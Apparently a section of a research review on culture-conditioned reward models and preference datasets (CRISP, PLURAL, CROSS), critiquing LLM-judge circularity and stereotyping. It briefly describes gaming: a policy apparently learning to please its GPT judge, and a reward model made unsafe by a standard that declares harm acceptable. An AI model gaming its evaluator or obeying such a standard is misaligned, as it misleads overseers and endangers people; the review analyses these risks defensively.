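In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave their reward model a culture and a situation and had it infer the norm. The team, from Harbin Institute of Technology and Huawei, collected 1,629 norms from three existing datasets covering 19 cultures. For each norm, language models wrote up to three situations that differed in time, place and the relationships between the people. One model then tried to answer each question without seeing the norm, and another checked whether the answer fitted the norm and whether the text had revealed it. The researchers used further prompts to repair faulty questions and dropped any that still failed after five rounds.

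In one example, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell present, and the norm is to open it in front of them. General reward models scored an answer about thanking everyone warmly and saving the present for later higher than one that recommended opening it, while CRISP ranked the two the other way around.

Ten language models answered each training question, and the researchers generated extra responses of deliberately varied quality. The only rater was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, which was given the norm and scored every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers formed ranked pairs from answers to the same question that had different scores, with at most eight pairs per question, and trained the reward model on them with the ordinary pairwise loss.

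The researchers tested it by best-of-16 selection on NormCompass, their own set of 222 questions, and on CultureForest, another benchmark of cultural situations:

| Reward model | Parameters | NormCompass, 1 to 5 | CultureForest, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP, small | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, large | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| INF-ORM, best general model on NormCompass | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |
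| QRM, best general model on CultureForest | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |

All seven general reward models did worse than random choice on CultureForest. CRISP beat models many times its size, which supports the case for training on cultural pairs.

The NormCompass scores are partly circular, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the training labels and the test scores. If it misapplies a norm or favors certain phrases, CRISP will learn the same error and the test will score it as correct. Some of CRISP's 0.09-point lead over INF-ORM could come from these shared errors.

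Yuan and colleagues had two people score 100 responses as a check. Agreement between people and GPT-5.6 Sol (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73) was about as high as between the two people (0.70). The two people had also read the norm, and they can't have belonged to all 19 cultures. The check suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol applies a stated norm much as a human reader would, but it doesn't show whether Germans themselves endorse the norm.

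CultureForest is a better check because it has its own scoring method, although two of its authors also worked on CRISP. The team used it again after training policies with GRPO. Some runs added a reward for explanations that relied on the right norm:

| Policy | Reward during training | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 3.27 | 56.2 |
| | Skywork, a general reward model | 3.52 | 24.0 |
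| | CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 |
| | CRISP and norm reward | 3.86 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 3.71 | 60.1 |
| | Skywork, a general reward model | 3.60 | 29.4 |
| | CRISP | 3.95 | 60.1 |
| | CRISP and norm reward | 4.01 | 58.8 |

With CRISP alone, Qwen3-8B gained 0.24 points on NormCompass and almost nothing on CultureForest, as one would expect if it had mainly learned to produce responses that GPT-5.6 Sol rates highly. The smaller Qwen model improved a little on both tests. A third policy, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gained almost 12 points on CultureForest from a much lower starting score. So some of the improvement is real, but the NormCompass figures alone probably overstate it.

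Stereotyping is a more basic concern, because every question has one norm behind it and therefore one kind of right answer. Some shy Germans hate opening presents in public, but the training pairs would have taught the reward model to mark down advice that suited them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their data may oversimplify varied practices, and warn against using it to make assumptions about individuals. Many of the norms are also about manners, such as tipping or table etiquette, where a mistake is embarrassing. Success with them is weak evidence that a reward model can handle disputes over alcohol or religion.

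### Survey answers turned into rankings

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people in each country said in the Integrated Values Survey, which covers about 157,000 people in 92 countries. The Cornell team chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept the 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave and left out questions about personal habits or the state of the world.

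Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred response that fits the person's views and a plausible alternative that does not. This produced about 500,000 ranked pairs. The respondents did not read any of the pairs, so the rankings are guesses about what they would choose based on their stated opinions.

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of five countries, so the country is not an input to the model. Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization similarly fits a separate reward model to each country. In the formula, *z* selects which set of parameters to use.

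They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of cultural values. The average distance from a country's GLOBE profile fell by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). A blind comparison followed, in which people from three of the countries saw two responses and chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" there:

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
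| The original Llama model | 72% | 58%, not significant | 71% | 66% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52%, not significant | – | 57%, not significant |

The judgments of the 176 participants show that people from those countries can see the differences, which CRISP's evaluation doesn't show. But the researchers selected the 36 dilemmas on which an automatic judge had found the largest differences between the models, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary requests. Participants were also asked to judge what was typical, not what was safe or what they would want for themselves. A response can seem typical because it fits a stereotype people hold about their own country.

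Respondents from the same country differ from one another about as much in the ranked pairs as in their original survey answers, but training a single reward model for each country loses most of this diversity. An Indian respondent who puts obedience first and another who puts independence first produce opposite rankings. A single model for India has to merge them, just as a global model merges the rankings of different countries.

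The trained copies also differed from each other much less than the real countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data kept 30%, so the training method accounts for part of the loss.

### Safe and unsafe answers about a picture

The projects above usually hide the norm in a text. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) hides it in the combination of a text and a picture. In one example, a user wants a housewarming present for a colleague in Iran who likes things made of glass, and asks where to buy the items in a photograph, which shows wine glasses. The question and the picture are each harmless alone, but together they amount to a request for a gift associated with alcohol, which Iran bans. The benchmark, CROSS, has 1,284 such examples from 16 countries.

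Qiu and colleagues then trained models on contrasting pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Unlike in ordinary safe-unsafe pairs, the unsafe answer may be harmless in another country. Recommending a shop for wine glasses is fine in Paris, for example, so the model has to connect the object with the country. Together with supervised fine-tuning, training on these pairs raised the share of GPT-4o's answers that recognised the relevant norm from 20% to 80%, and the share that complied with it from 26% to 81%.

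GPT-4o, which is now out of date, was also the automatic evaluator, so the circularity in CRISP's test applies here too. The compliance score has another weakness, because a model can comply without recognising the norm. A small Qwen model complied in 26% of cases but recognised the norm in only 3%. It often failed to identify what was in the picture, so it made no specific recommendation and could not break the norm. Labelling such an answer safe treats that failure as good judgement.

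A prompt can name a culture without the right answer depending on that culture. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, had a language model write hostile questions about topics such as gender and migration, and used 11 languages to stand for 11 cultures. One set has the same questions for every culture, each opening with a phrase such as "Specifically in Arabic culture". The other has different questions for each culture, including one about how immigrants devalue Arab labour markets. Mistral-7B, a small model, gave harmful answers 72% of the time before training on preferences from annotators of different cultures, and 3% after. This improvement need not reflect differences between cultures, because people almost everywhere would object to a model that endorsed an insult to Arabs or Bengalis. A model could also reach 0% by refusing to answer anything.

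### Limits that the context cannot change

A reward model that follows any standard it is given will also follow a bad one. CSRM marked far fewer responses unsafe when the standard expressly allowed the harm. Its designers intended this, but it lets whoever writes the standard remove most of the protection. Someone could, for example, describe a culture in which attacks on festivals are acceptable.

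A developer can guard against this by adding a fixed cost model, *C*<sub>0</sub>, that does not take the context as input:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\;r(x,y,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_0(x,y)\le 0$$

The plan for a massacre then fails under every standard, while all three answers about wine pass and the context determines which is best. This is easy to apply when choosing among finished responses. In reinforcement learning, limiting the average cost would not be enough, because many safe answers could offset a dangerous one.

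Deciding what belongs in *C*<sub>0</sub> is much harder. If a survey respondent thinks that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains responses that defend those views. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not want to impose their own values. In their tests, training hardly moved the models towards the countries' views on gender equality, perhaps because Llama's earlier safety training counteracted it. They ask whether a model that did move towards those views would be representing a culture or reproducing a harmful bias.

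A fixed limit that covered only mass violence and similar harms would probably meet little objection anywhere. One that also covered unequal treatment of women would overrule many people in some of the countries the model serves. There are good reasons to do that, including the interests of women there, whose views the national average may hide. But the developer would be making that decision, and no set of rankings from those countries would show a consensus for it.
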